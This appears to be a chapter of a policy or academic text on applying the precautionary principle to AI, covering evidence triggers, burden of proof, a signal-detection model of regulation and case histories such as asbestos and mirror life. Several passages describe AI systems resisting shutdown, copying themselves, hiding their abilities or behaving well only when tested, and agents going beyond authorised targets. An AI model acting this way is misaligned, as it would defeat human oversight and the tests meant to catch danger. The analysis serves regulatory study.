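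Prevention usually means a ban or tight limits. Stakeholders may still argue that the benefits are overwhelming, that a ban would create some other danger, or that nobody can fully control the activity. The agency then examines the argument through precautionary appraisal or deliberation. Neither process predetermines the outcome, so an agency may approve a product without conditions after precautionary appraisal.

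The team included people other than officials in screening, because even this early step involves choices about which harms count and how strong a statistical signal must be. Renn and colleagues admit that adding participants slows decisions, requires more compromise and makes the process harder for outsiders to follow. They therefore widen participation only where it is likely to improve the decision or is needed for fairness. Several institutions share a separate oversight role, in which they set and revise the criteria.

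The team tested whether screening could work in practice by applying two filters to organic chemicals. One, named after Pandora's box, measures how long a molecule lasts and how far it travels before it breaks down. A substance that typically lasts more than 50 days and travels more than 340 kilometres fails, whatever is known about its health effects. The other filter combines persistence with a tendency to build up in fat. The team ran both on 35 chemicals produced in large volumes in the United States and 44 covered by the Montreal, Kyoto and Stockholm agreements. Of the 35 high-volume chemicals, 30 passed outright, five needed a closer look and none failed. All 44 chemicals covered by the agreements failed at least one filter.

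The team searched for the cut-off values that best separated the same two groups of chemicals. The test therefore shows that two simple filters can reproduce decisions that took decades, but not that the filters would catch the next dangerous chemical.

The Pandora filter is still a useful model for AI because it detects irreversibility before anyone has identified a specific harm. A developer who publishes a model's weights (the numbers produced by training and needed to run the model) cannot recall the copies, which last indefinitely and can spread anywhere. A developer who keeps the weights on its own servers can withdraw the model in an afternoon, provided nobody has stolen them. A filter based only on persistence and spread would stop every published model, even the weakest, so an AI version would have to combine the difficulty of recall with some measure of dangerous ability.

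The second question in the table has a similar gap. Novelty is one of its criteria, but if novelty alone were enough, every new product would need precautionary appraisal, including every new drug before its first human trial. Before asking whether a threat is uncertain, an agency needs a reason to call it a threat. Lawyers and philosophers have tried to supply that reason by defining a trigger, a combination of possible harm and evidence that justifies precautionary treatment. Todt and Lujan (2014) give a typical version, which requires "reasonable indications" of highly damaging, irreversible or systemic effects but allows the data to be inconclusive.

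### How severe the harm must be

Rio Principle 15 applies to threats of "serious or irreversible" damage, which are two separate criteria. Seriousness refers to the size of the damage. For well-studied dangers, regulators can set a numerical threshold, such as a rate of railway deaths. For others, they rely on intrinsic properties, so the screening model treats a substance that causes cancer as a serious threat before anyone has counted the cases.

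Damage is irreversible if nobody can restore the earlier state within a useful time and at a bearable cost. Without those limits, all damage would be irreversible, since no one can undo an event. Irreversible harm can also be trivial, so an agency that took the "or" in the Rio Declaration's "serious or irreversible damage" literally would have to apply precaution to any small permanent change. In practice, irreversibility works better as a reason to treat a harm of a given size more strictly.

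Catastrophic harm is harm on a scale that a society cannot absorb or recover from by ordinary means, but definitions set very different thresholds. SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, defined one kind of "critical harm" as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model acting with limited human oversight. The forecasting tournament described earlier counted only events that killed a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reserves the term "existential risk" for premature human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A minister who asks an adviser whether AI could be catastrophic will get different answers depending on which definition she means.

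The graver the potential harm, the less evidence is usually required to justify precaution. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) point out in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that even Cass Sunstein, whose *Laws of Fear* is among the best-known attacks on the precautionary principle, asks for less proof when nobody can assign a probability to a potential catastrophe, and endorses a large margin of safety in such cases. But if the required evidence kept falling as the imagined harm grew, a sufficiently terrible scenario would justify precaution without any evidence, so the trigger for precaution needs a minimum standard of evidence.

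### How much evidence is enough

The leading European case is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). In 1998 the EU's Council of Ministers banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to pig and poultry feed to make the animals grow faster, because resistant bacteria might pass from livestock to people. The manufacturer sued and, according to UNEP (2002), argued that the EU institutions had made errors in assessing and managing the risk and had misapplied the precautionary principle. The Court of First Instance rejected all the company's claims.

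*Precautionary Principle: New Developments in the Case Law of the Court of First Instance* quotes the judges on how much evidence officials need before acting. Officials do not need conclusive evidence that the risk is real or how serious it would be, since requiring this would permit action only after the damage. But they may not act on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". The court reasoned that zero risk does not exist, so if bare possibility were enough, officials could ban any product they disliked and no court could review the decision. Officials must first obtain a scientific assessment, which judges can then check. In this case the Council had gone against its own scientific committee, which the court allowed because the Council had other evidence and explained its reasons.

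Other courts have set a similar minimum for the evidence needed to justify precaution. The Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea looks for "plausible indications of potential risks". World Trade Organization judges let governments rely in good faith on a minority view from qualified and respected scientists. Governments can therefore take precautions when scientists disagree, but not on the basis of one person's claim with no data behind it.

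Philosophers reached a similar minimum through different reasoning. Stephen Gardiner argued in 2006 that the core of the precautionary principle is a rule called maximin, under which people choose the option with the least bad worst outcome. Applying this rule to every decision would be absurd, because it would rule out everyday risks such as driving. John Rawls had defended it only when people cannot rely on the probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and could not accept some of the possible outcomes of the other options. Gardiner added a fourth condition, that the outcomes must be realistic, because otherwise anyone could control the decision by inventing a bad enough outcome.

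Rawls's condition that people care little about gains beyond the cautious minimum is the hardest to meet for AI. Someone who expects AI to cure a child's disease cares a great deal about those gains. Gardiner's rule is therefore clear for a technology with modest benefits and a terrible worst case, but much less clear for one whose advocates promise new medicines.

In Daniel Steel's 2015 book on the precautionary principle, each version of the principle has a harm condition, a knowledge condition and a recommended measure. Someone who relaxes one of these can tighten another. A scientifically credible mechanism for the harm can meet the knowledge condition, but a bare possibility is not enough. Steel also requires consistency, which means that a version must not recommend a measure if the measure's own dangers would lead the same version to forbid it.

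### Would any imaginable catastrophe qualify?

The philosopher Neil Manson stated this objection to the precautionary principle in 2002, comparing the principle with Pascal's wager. If the mere possibility of a catastrophe is enough to require preventive action, climate change requires a ban on fossil fuels. But a ban might cause an economic collapse and then a nuclear war, so the same rule also forbids the ban. One can imagine a disaster resulting from any measure, just as one can imagine a rival god who punishes belief in Pascal's God.

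This objection is decisive against a trigger with no minimum. Steel's consistency requirement and the Pfizer limit are both meant to answer it, and they exclude some frightening scenarios. Before the Large Hadron Collider opened in 2008, some people feared that its collisions would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The scenario had a rough mechanism, but physicists answered that cosmic rays have struck the Earth and other bodies with at least as much energy for billions of years without destroying the Earth. The scenario failed the test because established observations contradicted its mechanism.

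A subtler form of the objection is that a clever person can break almost any disaster into steps that each sound credible. If a scenario has five steps and each has a 1 in 5 chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has a chance of about 1 in 3,000, yet an audience that finds each step credible may think the whole sequence is likely. Assessors can ask for separate evidence for each step and name the weakest one. But they cannot measure plausibility, and a hostile panel and a sympathetic one may disagree about the same scenario. This is tolerable if the trigger leads only to a closer look, but it would be much harder to defend if the trigger led straight to a ban.

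### Mirror life and loss of control

In December 2024, Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, and 37 other scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror life. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of hands, and known life uses one form of each. Its proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, and its DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody has made one, and the group thought doing so would take at least a decade.

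Mirror bacteria would be dangerous because immune systems detect bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules, and cut up foreign proteins with enzymes that barely work on mirror versions. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not reproduce in mirror ones. A mirror bacterium that found enough food could therefore infect people, animals and plants, and spread with few natural enemies. It could not use many nutrients because they have the wrong handedness, but some, such as glycerol, have no handedness.

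No incident supports this argument, but laboratory work supports several of its steps. In an experiment published in 1993, for example, animals produced antibodies against an ordinary protein but essentially none against its mirror image. The weakest step concerns whether a mirror bacterium could find enough food inside an animal, because nobody has measured how fast one would grow there. Measuring this directly would require creating one, which is the act being evaluated.

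Adamala and her colleagues concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Some of them, including Adamala, had previously been working towards mirror cells themselves. They did not object to making mirror molecules, some of which could become useful drugs.

Scientists met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025 and in Manchester that September to continue discussing mirror life. The harder question is now where research towards a living mirror cell should stop. A mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, would help chemists produce drugs but would also be a large step towards such a cell. In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* noted that the world still had no agreed plan.

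AI loss of control has a different pattern of evidence.

| | Mirror bacteria | Loss of control of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Does the technology exist? | No | Yes, in weaker forms than the catastrophic scenarios assume |
| Mechanism | Derived from well-tested biochemistry | Derived from arguments about goals and from experiments on current models |
| Incidents | None | Several, none catastrophic |
| Weakest step | Finding enough food in a host | From a contained failure to one that nobody can stop |
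| Expert opinion | Broad agreement among those who have studied it, some dissent | Deep division |
| Cost of abstaining | Small, since mirror molecules remain available | Potentially very large |

Druzin and colleagues summarise the theoretical case. A system pursuing almost any objective has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not then achieve that objective. It might copy itself to other computers or conceal its abilities. Its developers may also specify an objective badly, so that the system does what they asked rather than what they meant. These arguments concern how a very capable system would behave, and no theory of AI is as well tested as protein chemistry.

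AI agents have already been involved in incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in and GPT-5.6 Sol's departures from its authorised targets, so this part of the threat is no longer hypothetical. Under the screening model, break-ins by agents belong under prevention with other serious, established threats, and a company that calls them speculative misclassifies them. It remains uncertain whether such incidents could lead to a catastrophe that nobody can stop. That risk has a credible mechanism and some supporting observations, so it meets the minimum set by the court in Pfizer and qualifies for precautionary appraisal.

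The mechanism by which mirror life could cause harm is enough on its own to meet the same minimum for precaution. The case for banning mirror life outright is also much stronger than the case for banning AI, mainly because the world would lose so little from a ban.

### Precaution in AI practice

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* already refers to precaution by name. It is the part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI that covers the most advanced models, and companies sign it voluntarily as a way of meeting their duties under the AI Act. In recital (g), signatories recognise the "important role of the Precautionary Principle", especially for systemic risks where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment. They therefore recognise that, when they identify systemic risks, they should consider where current trends in adoption and in research and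 development are heading.

This use of the principle is narrow because the recital concerns which risks a company looks for and requires no particular safeguard once the company finds one. It does rule out the common excuse that a danger need not be considered because today's model cannot yet cause it. A commitment elsewhere in the chapter gives the recital some practical force by requiring signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. The trends are unreliable, as METR's trouble with its own measurements shows. An extrapolation with stated assumptions and an honest range still counts as scientific evidence in the Pfizer judges' sense, unlike a confident line drawn through the last three data points.

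Signatories go further in another recital, accepting that they will often have to use at least the state of the art to manage systemic risk, unless they can conclusively rule out the risk by simpler means.

Anthropic applied similar reasoning in May 2025, two months before the code appeared, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stronger safeguards in its own policy. The relevant capability threshold was being able to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had clearly ruled out that any earlier model crossed this threshold. It said it could no longer do so for Opus 4 and was acting as a precaution, though it had not found that the model crossed the threshold. In one of its tests, people who used Opus 4 to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored about two and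 a half times as high as people who had only the internet. The safeguards included classifiers to block dangerous requests and tighter security against theft of the weights.

The decision has both parts of a trigger. Anthropic had set the severity in advance with its threshold, and the evidence was a test result too close to that threshold for the company to rule out that the model had crossed it. The phrase "cannot rule out" distinguished between cases, because in the same month Anthropic did rule out the need for ASL-3 for a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, and the need for the next level up for Opus 4. OpenAI also used "cannot rule out" about GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability in August 2026.

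The formula may become less informative, though. As models pass every available test, developers will be unable to rule out more and more dangers, and the formula will then reflect the weakness of the tests more than the strength of the model. Anthropic also wrote the threshold, designed the tests and judged the result. The precaution was a comparatively small burden, since Anthropic still released the model on schedule, so this case doesn't show how a company would act if the same evidence called for holding a product back.

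### Does international law already require action?

Legal scholars Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that international law requires states to apply precaution to AI. They regard the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law that has spread from the environment to public health and dangerous technology. They also argue that alarm among leading AI researchers is enough to establish a threat of serious or irreversible damage. In their view, states must therefore act with due diligence, which means taking appropriate steps against the threat and cooperating with each other.

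They then connect the precautionary principle to the right to life because few international courts could hear a case about precaution and AI as such, while human rights tribunals already exist and hear complaints. The UN Human Rights Committee interprets the right to life as requiring states to protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats, even threats that never result in a death. This duty covers dangers from private companies, and states can be responsible for harm that begins on their territory and reaches people abroad.

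Each step is open to challenge. In 2006, a World Trade Organization panel observed that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as part of customary law, and in 2011 the seabed chamber saw only "a trend" towards making it so. Some scholars hold that in general international law it still applies only to the environment. The Human Rights Committee endorsed a precautionary approach, but in a passage about environmental degradation and climate change. Druzin and colleagues report most of these difficulties themselves.

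The evidence required is another problem. In cases about protecting individuals from violence, the European Court of Human Rights has asked whether the authorities knew, or should have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to life. The risk of extinction from AI would be unlikely to meet that test. The Human Rights Committee is more flexible. In *Daniel Billy v Australia* it considered sea-level rise 10 to 15 years ahead, which suggests that a threat need not be imminent. But the majority in that case found violations only of other rights, not of the right to life. Human rights law also places no direct obligations on companies, so even a successful claim would oblige a government to regulate without specifying how.

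The argument is more convincing as a defence of an existing restriction than as a demand for a new one. If a country restricts a dangerous AI product and a trading partner complains, the country can credibly defend itself by citing the rulings on minority scientific opinion. A court is much less likely to order an unwilling government to restrict the product.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

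Governments that are free to act still disagree about how much they should know before acting. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 16 others wrote that evidence of risk should meet a high standard before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policy. Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing SB 1047, saying California's approach had to rest on empirical evidence.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replied that the available evidence is biased. Developers decide what to disclose, some harms are far harder to measure than others, and the companies that regulation would affect pay for much of the research. Past performance is also little evidence about a failure that has not happened yet. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine missions before it broke apart on the tenth. The paper adds that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used demands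 for more evidence to delay regulation for years. It also objects that five of the 17 people who wrote the 2024 article had industry positions that the article did not disclose.

Casper and colleagues' main contribution is a distinction between two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by forbidding a release. Process regulation governs how they do it, for example by requiring them to register a model, report incidents or document their tests. Thin evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because the rule produces the missing evidence and does little damage if the danger turns out not to exist. The paper lists 15 process measures and judges that by February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine of them and Britain one.

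They slightly underestimate the burden on developers. Some of the 15 steps, such as independent risk assessments before release, could delay a product by weeks, which would affect a small company more than Google. They reply that large developers have already promised similar steps, which is a fair point but applies only to the developers who made those promises.

By July 2025, when Bommasani and a larger group restated their position, the two sides were closer than their papers' titles suggest. The group also warned that industries have used uncertainty to justify inaction, and said that policymakers should act even while evidence is thin. They recommended testing before release, more public disclosure, monitoring of harms after release and legal protection for outside researchers. Most of these recommendations overlap with the 15 measures.

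Some differences remain. Bommasani's group would have governments encourage testing before release, whereas Casper and colleagues would let governments require it. Bommasani's group wants to focus on marginal risk, meaning the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. This makes sense for help with weapons, but it has no obvious application to loss of control, since a search engine cannot escape human control. Bommasani's group also distrusts rules based on the amount of computing power a developer used in training. Casper and colleagues accept such rules as a temporary proxy, because registering a developer by mistake would at worst create unnecessary paperwork.

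The distinction between process and substance suggests that AI needs more than one trigger. A credible mechanism for harm is enough to justify registration, testing and incident reports. Forbidding a release should require stronger evidence, such as a test result near a threshold set beforehand. Mirror life is the hard case, because registration and reporting would be little help if the first mirror organism escaped. Where a single event could be irreversible and no safe test exists, a well-supported mechanism may have to justify a prohibition by itself.

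## Setting the burden and standard of proof

Once a threat qualifies for precaution, someone must make the case for letting the activity start or continue, or for stopping it. The Wingspread participants gave this duty to the activity's proponent. The "burden of proof" combines four questions, although later debate has often treated it as a single choice between industry and the state. The questions are what kind of evidence counts, how confident it must make the decision-maker, who must do the persuading, and who pays for the analysis. A government can answer each one separately, as the rules for medicines and chemicals show.

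### Four questions in one phrase

| Question | New medicines (United States) | Chemicals (EU registration) |
|---|---|---|
| What evidence counts? | Well-controlled clinical trials | Standard laboratory tests, with more required at higher tonnages |
| What level of proof? | The drug works and its benefits outweigh its risks | The dossier is complete |
| Who must persuade? | The manufacturer, before sale | The authority, if it wants a restriction |
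| Who pays? | The manufacturer, through trials and fees | Manufacturers and importers |

American medicines law comes close to the Wingspread ideal. After the sedative thalidomide injured thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States, Congress required manufacturers in 1962 to show through well-controlled trials that a drug works. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has traditionally expected two such trials. By the usual statistical convention, a useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of seeming to help in one trial, and so about a 1 in 1,600 chance in both. Safety has no equivalent figure. The FDA tolerates side effects in a cancer drug that it would not accept in a headache pill, so the level of proof varies with what the patient stands to gain.

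The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, took effect in 2007 with the rule "no data, no market". Before then, companies had to test new chemicals, but authorities had to justify any request for tests on the roughly 100,000 already on sale. Now a company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it and supply data. The European Chemicals Agency checks that each dossier is complete but examines only some of them in depth, so registration does not show that a substance is safe. A government that wants to restrict a substance must still show that the risk is unacceptable. Companies have to justify using a substance only if it is on a short list of very dangerous ones that require authorisation.

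REACH therefore made industry pay for the analysis of most chemicals but required it to persuade regulators about only a few. The change in who pays matters in itself, since under the older rules a manufacturer benefited from never testing a substance because it had no awkward results to explain. The drawback is that the company paying for a study usually chooses the laboratory.

### Matching the standard to the stakes

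People can reasonably act differently on the same evidence. In 1917 Britain's Factory Department found too little evidence against asbestos to justify further action. By 1918, as Gee and Greenberg recount in *Asbestos*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons*, insurers in the United States and Canada had seen enough to refuse cover to asbestos workers. Unlike the inspectors, the insurers would have to pay claims if they were wrong about the danger.

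When a technology's safety is uncertain, regulators may restrict it when it is safe (a false positive, or type I error) or permit it when it is harmful (a false negative, or type II error). Many scientists limit the chance of a false positive to 5 per cent whatever the subject, which protects the literature from spurious findings but takes no account of the harm a missed hazard could do. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* criticises scientists who carry this caution into policy by waiting for very strong evidence before they accept that something causes harm.

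A decision-maker who wants the lowest expected cost would let the standard follow the stakes. Let *c* be the cost of a mistaken restriction and *C* the cost of a mistaken permission, each measured against the right decision. She should then restrict the activity when the probability of harm, given all the evidence, exceeds

*c* / (*c* + *C*).

If wrongly permitting a technology would do as much harm as wrongly restricting it, restriction is justified when the probability of harm exceeds one half, which is the "more likely than not" standard of civil courts. If wrongly permitting it would do 1,000 times as much harm, the threshold falls to about 0.1 per cent. The economist Talbot Page made this argument about toxic chemicals in 1978. According to an account published by the US National Academies, he held that where the possible harm is many times greater than the benefit, "at least a reasonable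 doubt" about safety may be enough to justify action. He also thought that simple legal rules of thumb might come closer to the lowest expected cost than elaborate attempts to quantify the risks.

### Kaivanto's model

*The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, extends this reasoning to regulators with imperfect tests. It uses signal detection theory, which engineers first applied to radar operators deciding whether a blip was an aircraft.

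Suppose every AI system is either safe or harmful, and a test gives each one a score. The likelihood ratio of a score is how many times more probable the score would be if the system were harmful than if it were safe. The regulator minimises expected cost by restricting a system when this ratio exceeds

*B* = (P(safe) × *c*) / (P(harmful) × *C*),

where the probabilities are those that held before the test. Now suppose that the scores of safe systems follow a normal distribution with mean 0, and those of harmful systems a normal distribution with mean *d′*, both with a variance of 1. The number *d′* measures how well the test separates the two groups. At score *x*, the likelihood ratio is exp(*d′x* − *d′*²/2). Setting this equal to *B* and taking logarithms gives the cut-off above which the regulator restricts:

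*x\** = *d′*/2 + ln(*B*)/*d′*.

Suppose 1 per cent of systems are harmful, a mistaken restriction causes a loss of 1, and a mistaken permission causes a loss of 1,000. Then *B* = (0.99 × 1) / (0.01 × 1,000) = 0.099.

| Quality of test (*d′*) | Cut-off | Safe systems restricted (%) | Harmful systems permitted (%) | Average cost per system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.81 | 96.5 | 0.2 | 0.98 |
| 2 | −0.16 | 56 | 1.6 | 0.71 |
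| 3 | 0.73 | 23 | 1.2 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 1.42 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.13 |

Without a test, the regulator would do best to restrict every system, because the average loss per system would be 0.99, compared with 10 if every system were permitted. The weakest test in the table barely improves on a total ban. A test with a *d′* of 3 cuts the loss by almost two-thirds, and nearly all of that reduction comes from releasing safe systems that a weaker test would have held back. Better tests therefore reduce the losses from precaution, and developers of safe systems gain the most, which is a good reason to make developers pay for the tests. Tests should not be judged only by how many harmful systems get through, because the weakest test in the table lets through the fewest.

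In this model, the burden of proof should fall on the developer when *B* is below 1, because the regulator's best decision without evidence is then to restrict. In the example, changing that decision takes a test score about ten times as likely from a safe system as from a harmful one. With a *d′* of 1, only 3.5 per cent of safe systems would achieve such a score, so an honest developer with a safe product would usually fail because the test is poor. Tests this weak are common in AI. The novice laboratory trial had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which corresponds to a *d′* of roughly 1.3 to 1.6, depending on the statistical convention.

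Kaivanto next considers when a regulator should wait for the test result. If the best cut-off is so low that practically any score would lead to a restriction, the regulator should restrict the technology at once. If it is so high that practically any score would lead to permission, the regulator should let the technology proceed. Between these extremes the result could change the decision, so he recommends waiting and monitoring. In his illustration, the regulator stops waiting and restricts the technology once the best cut-off would restrict about 99.6 per cent of safe systems. By that standard, the regulator should still wait in the example with a *d′* of 1. Immediate restriction would be justified only if a mistaken permission were about 2,300 times as bad as a mistaken restriction. With a *d′* of 3, it would have to be about 25 million times as bad.

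This gives a mathematical form to the Rio drafters' claim that uncertainty is no reason for delay. The less a test can distinguish, the less there is to gain by waiting for it. But when *B* is above 1, weak science equally supports immediate permission, which Kaivanto thinks helps to explain political polarisation. People who distrust the science altogether treat *d′* as zero, so whether they want a ban or no restrictions depends only on their view of the costs.

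*B* also depends on the measure, because registering a harmless model costs far less than banning it. Kaivanto concludes that it makes sense to ask whether precaution applies only when the measure is specified. This is a reasonable correction to any screening procedure that assigns a whole technology to one regulatory process, though an agency still needs a way to decide which threats to analyse first.

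He uses the model to explain regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new products on a limited scale under a regulator's supervision, usually for about six months. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority popularised them in 2016, and by 2024 there were 142 operating worldwide. A sandbox limits how many people a mistaken permission can harm, which keeps the decision in the waiting zone while the regulator improves the test. Britain's medicines regulator runs one called AI Airlock for medical software intended for the National Health Service.

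Kaivanto considers foundation models (general-purpose models on which companies build other products) unsuited to sandboxes. A regulator can list what may go wrong with software that reads scans, but careful, careless and malicious people can use a foundation model in an open-ended range of ways, so nobody can list the possible interventions or work out *c* and *C*. For the same reason, nobody can apply his formula to a foundation model as a whole. The formula is more promising for one ability at a time, such as finding flaws in software, where a regulator can at least describe the harm and the measure.

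### What the formula assumes

Even for a single ability, the regulator needs numbers that may not exist, such as the share of systems that are harmful. The Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics put the danger from AI as a whole at 0.12 per cent, and its worried group put it at 20 per cent. A similar disagreement about the share of harmful systems would greatly change how many safe systems the rule restricts. With a *d′* of 3 and the same costs as before, the rule would restrict about 8 per cent of safe systems if 0.12 per cent of all systems were harmful, and about 63 per cent if 20 per cent were.

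The costs have to be finite, and people have to agree on them. If someone gives extinction an infinite cost, *B* falls to zero and the rule restricts every system regardless of the test result. Kaivanto regards strong versions of precaution as commitments of this kind, which their holders refuse to trade against anything. He accepts that interest groups would fight over every number in the formula.

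The model also classifies systems as either safe or harmful. Page's analysis does the same, and the National Academies volume that discusses it objects that actual decisions are generally less black and white, since a substance can be more or less carcinogenic. Likewise, an AI model may be safe behind a company's filters and dangerous without them.

The hardest number to obtain is *d′*. To estimate it, a regulator needs scores from systems already known to be harmful. Hospitals have plenty of scans with confirmed tumours, but nobody has a collection of models that escaped control and caused a catastrophe. If a dangerous model also recognised the test and behaved well during it, its score would move towards those of the safe group, and the true *d′* would be lower than the measured one. The formula would then give a precise but badly wrong answer. Its qualitative lessons are more reliable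 than its numbers. Evidence should count for more as tests improve, and the standard of proof should depend on how serious each error would be.

### The record of both errors

Historical cases offer another way to compare the errors, and the consequences of delaying a ban on asbestos are among the best documented. Gee and Greenberg cite a Dutch estimate that a ban in 1965, rather than in 1993, would have spared the Netherlands some 34,000 victims and 41 billion guilders (about €19 billion) in building and compensation costs. Those victims make up almost two-thirds of the 52,600 that the Dutch authorities expected between 1969 and 2030. By 1965 most experts already accepted that asbestos causes mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen.

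The estimate comes from a 1999 study for Greenpeace Netherlands, which had an interest in a high figure, and it leaves out the benefit of asbestos as fire protection. Gee and Greenberg report that substitutes existed for most uses by the 1970s, so that benefit was probably much smaller by the end of the period than in 1965. Even if the estimate were double the true number of victims, 17,000 people would be a very large toll for 28 years of delay in one small country.

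Asbestos also shows why a demand for proof of harm can be impossible to meet in time. Mesothelioma appears about 40 years after exposure on average. By the time doctors could measure the harm from one decade's dust, factories had become cleaner, and companies could say that the findings no longer applied. Gee and Greenberg call this gap the "latency lacuna". Company visitors also heard about healthy retired workers who came to the annual pensioners' party, but this evidence left out the workers who had died.

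In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the agency's second *Late lessons* volume, Hansen and Tickner looked for the opposite error. They collected 88 cases that someone had called an overreaction to an environmental or health risk. They accepted as false alarms only the four in which regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", which starts at 67 per cent on their scale, that the risk did not exist.

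One was the American programme of 1976 to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came. About 40 million people had been vaccinated when officials suspended the programme over reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease and six deaths from it. Another was the 1977 requirement for cancer warnings on saccharin, a sweetener that causes bladder tumours in rats by a mechanism that most scientists consider irrelevant to humans. The others were the FDA's long reluctance to allow the irradiation of food, and a decision to plant extra maize in 1971 in case a crop disease returned as severely as before. Only the saccharin and irradiation cases involved restrictions on a product, while the flu and maize programmes were large interventions, which show that precaution can also mean doing too much.

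Hansen and Tickner placed the other 84 cases in groups:

| Their verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Measure would create, or did create, another risk | 6 |
| False positive | 4 |

They conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives, but the table doesn't support a comparison that strong. Most of the 88 cases came from a handful of books by people looking for overreactions, so they are not a sample of regulatory decisions. The cases in the first *Late lessons* volume were chosen because officials had failed to act. Because the two collections were put together so differently, comparing them cannot show which error is more common.

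False positives are also hard to find because the definition requires good evidence that the activity was safe. A ban removes the users whom researchers would have studied and the company that would have paid for the research. Products that never reached the market leave even less evidence. If all 32 unsettled cases turned out to be harmless and officials had regulated every one, the number of false positives would rise from four to 36. That assumption is extreme, but it shows how much the result depends on the unsettled cases.

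The statistician Louis Anthony Cox objected to the criteria. The 88-case review first appeared as *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), and Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, replied that it labelled many highly uncertain risks "real". Acid rain illustrates the difficulty. Critics had said it posed little or no threat to America's forests, crops or lakes. A federal assessment found no known damage in most forests but harm to some sensitive ones at high elevations, and Hansen and Tickner counted the risk as real. A risk did exist, but the critics had also disputed its size.

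Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently. They also suggest that false positives may be rare because regulators have worked hard to avoid them, which has led to more false negatives. If so, the record comes from agencies with a high cut-off in Kaivanto's sense. It is good evidence against the claim that past regulation consisted largely of panics, but we cannot use it to predict how many mistaken restrictions a more precautionary system would produce.

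### The case for permission by default

Some would leave the burden of proof with regulators. Since 2013 a group of European companies has promoted an innovation principle, under which EU institutions should fully assess and address the effect on innovation whenever they consider new rules. The American policy analyst Adam Thierer goes further with what he calls permissionless innovation, which would allow experiments with new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will cause serious harm. In 2019 Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin applied this approach to AI for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, arguing that speculative concerns should not hold back concrete benefits.

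Supporters of this position argue first that the harm from mistaken restrictions is invisible. A patient who dies because a diagnostic program arrived five years late never learns that it could have existed, and no inquiry follows. An official who approves a harmful product may lose her career, so she has a reason to be too strict even before anyone tells her to be precautionary. People also learn much about a technology only by using it. The developer of a translation program can discover mistakes from millions of users and correct them within weeks, while courts compensate anyone who suffers a loss. Heavy demands for proof also favour companies large enough to meet them.

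Kaivanto's formula supports this reasoning for ordinary products. If 1 per cent of systems are harmful and both errors are equally bad, *B* is 99, and a test with a *d′* of 1 should almost never change the decision to permit. He sees no conflict between a modest innovation principle and a modest precautionary principle, since both require officials to weigh the full consequences of each error.

The argument about blame holds mainly where an official has to sign an approval. Where products need no approval, no official signs off on a harmful one before it goes on sale. Hansen and Tickner describe how an agency that acknowledges a hazard invites demands for action and legal challenges from industry, which gives it a reason to stay quiet. AI models need no approval in most countries, so the pressure on officials there is more likely to favour permitting them.

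Thierer's default also depends on people being able to repair the damage later. That is reasonable for mistranslations but not for a stolen copy of a dangerous model. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) points to the connections between AI and other systems in response to the complaint that precaution fails a cost-benefit test. Because of feedback and cascading failures, mistakenly permitting an AI system can do much more harm than the first accident suggests, so the cost-benefit test itself may favour precaution.

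It also matters who has to make the "compelling case". If the developer holds the evidence but outsiders must make the case, the developer gains by not looking for evidence of harm. Druzin and colleagues complain that opponents of AI regulation rely on scientific uncertainty to ignore calls for action. That strategy is rational when permission is the default. Requiring developers to produce the evidence would remove the advantage, even if the state still had to justify any ban.

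### Who bears the burden for AI

The law on frontier AI currently resembles REACH registration more than medicines licensing. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risks and to reduce those risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company approaches both laws. Its procedures cover released models and, in some cases, models OpenAI uses only internally, where the concern is that they might evade human oversight.

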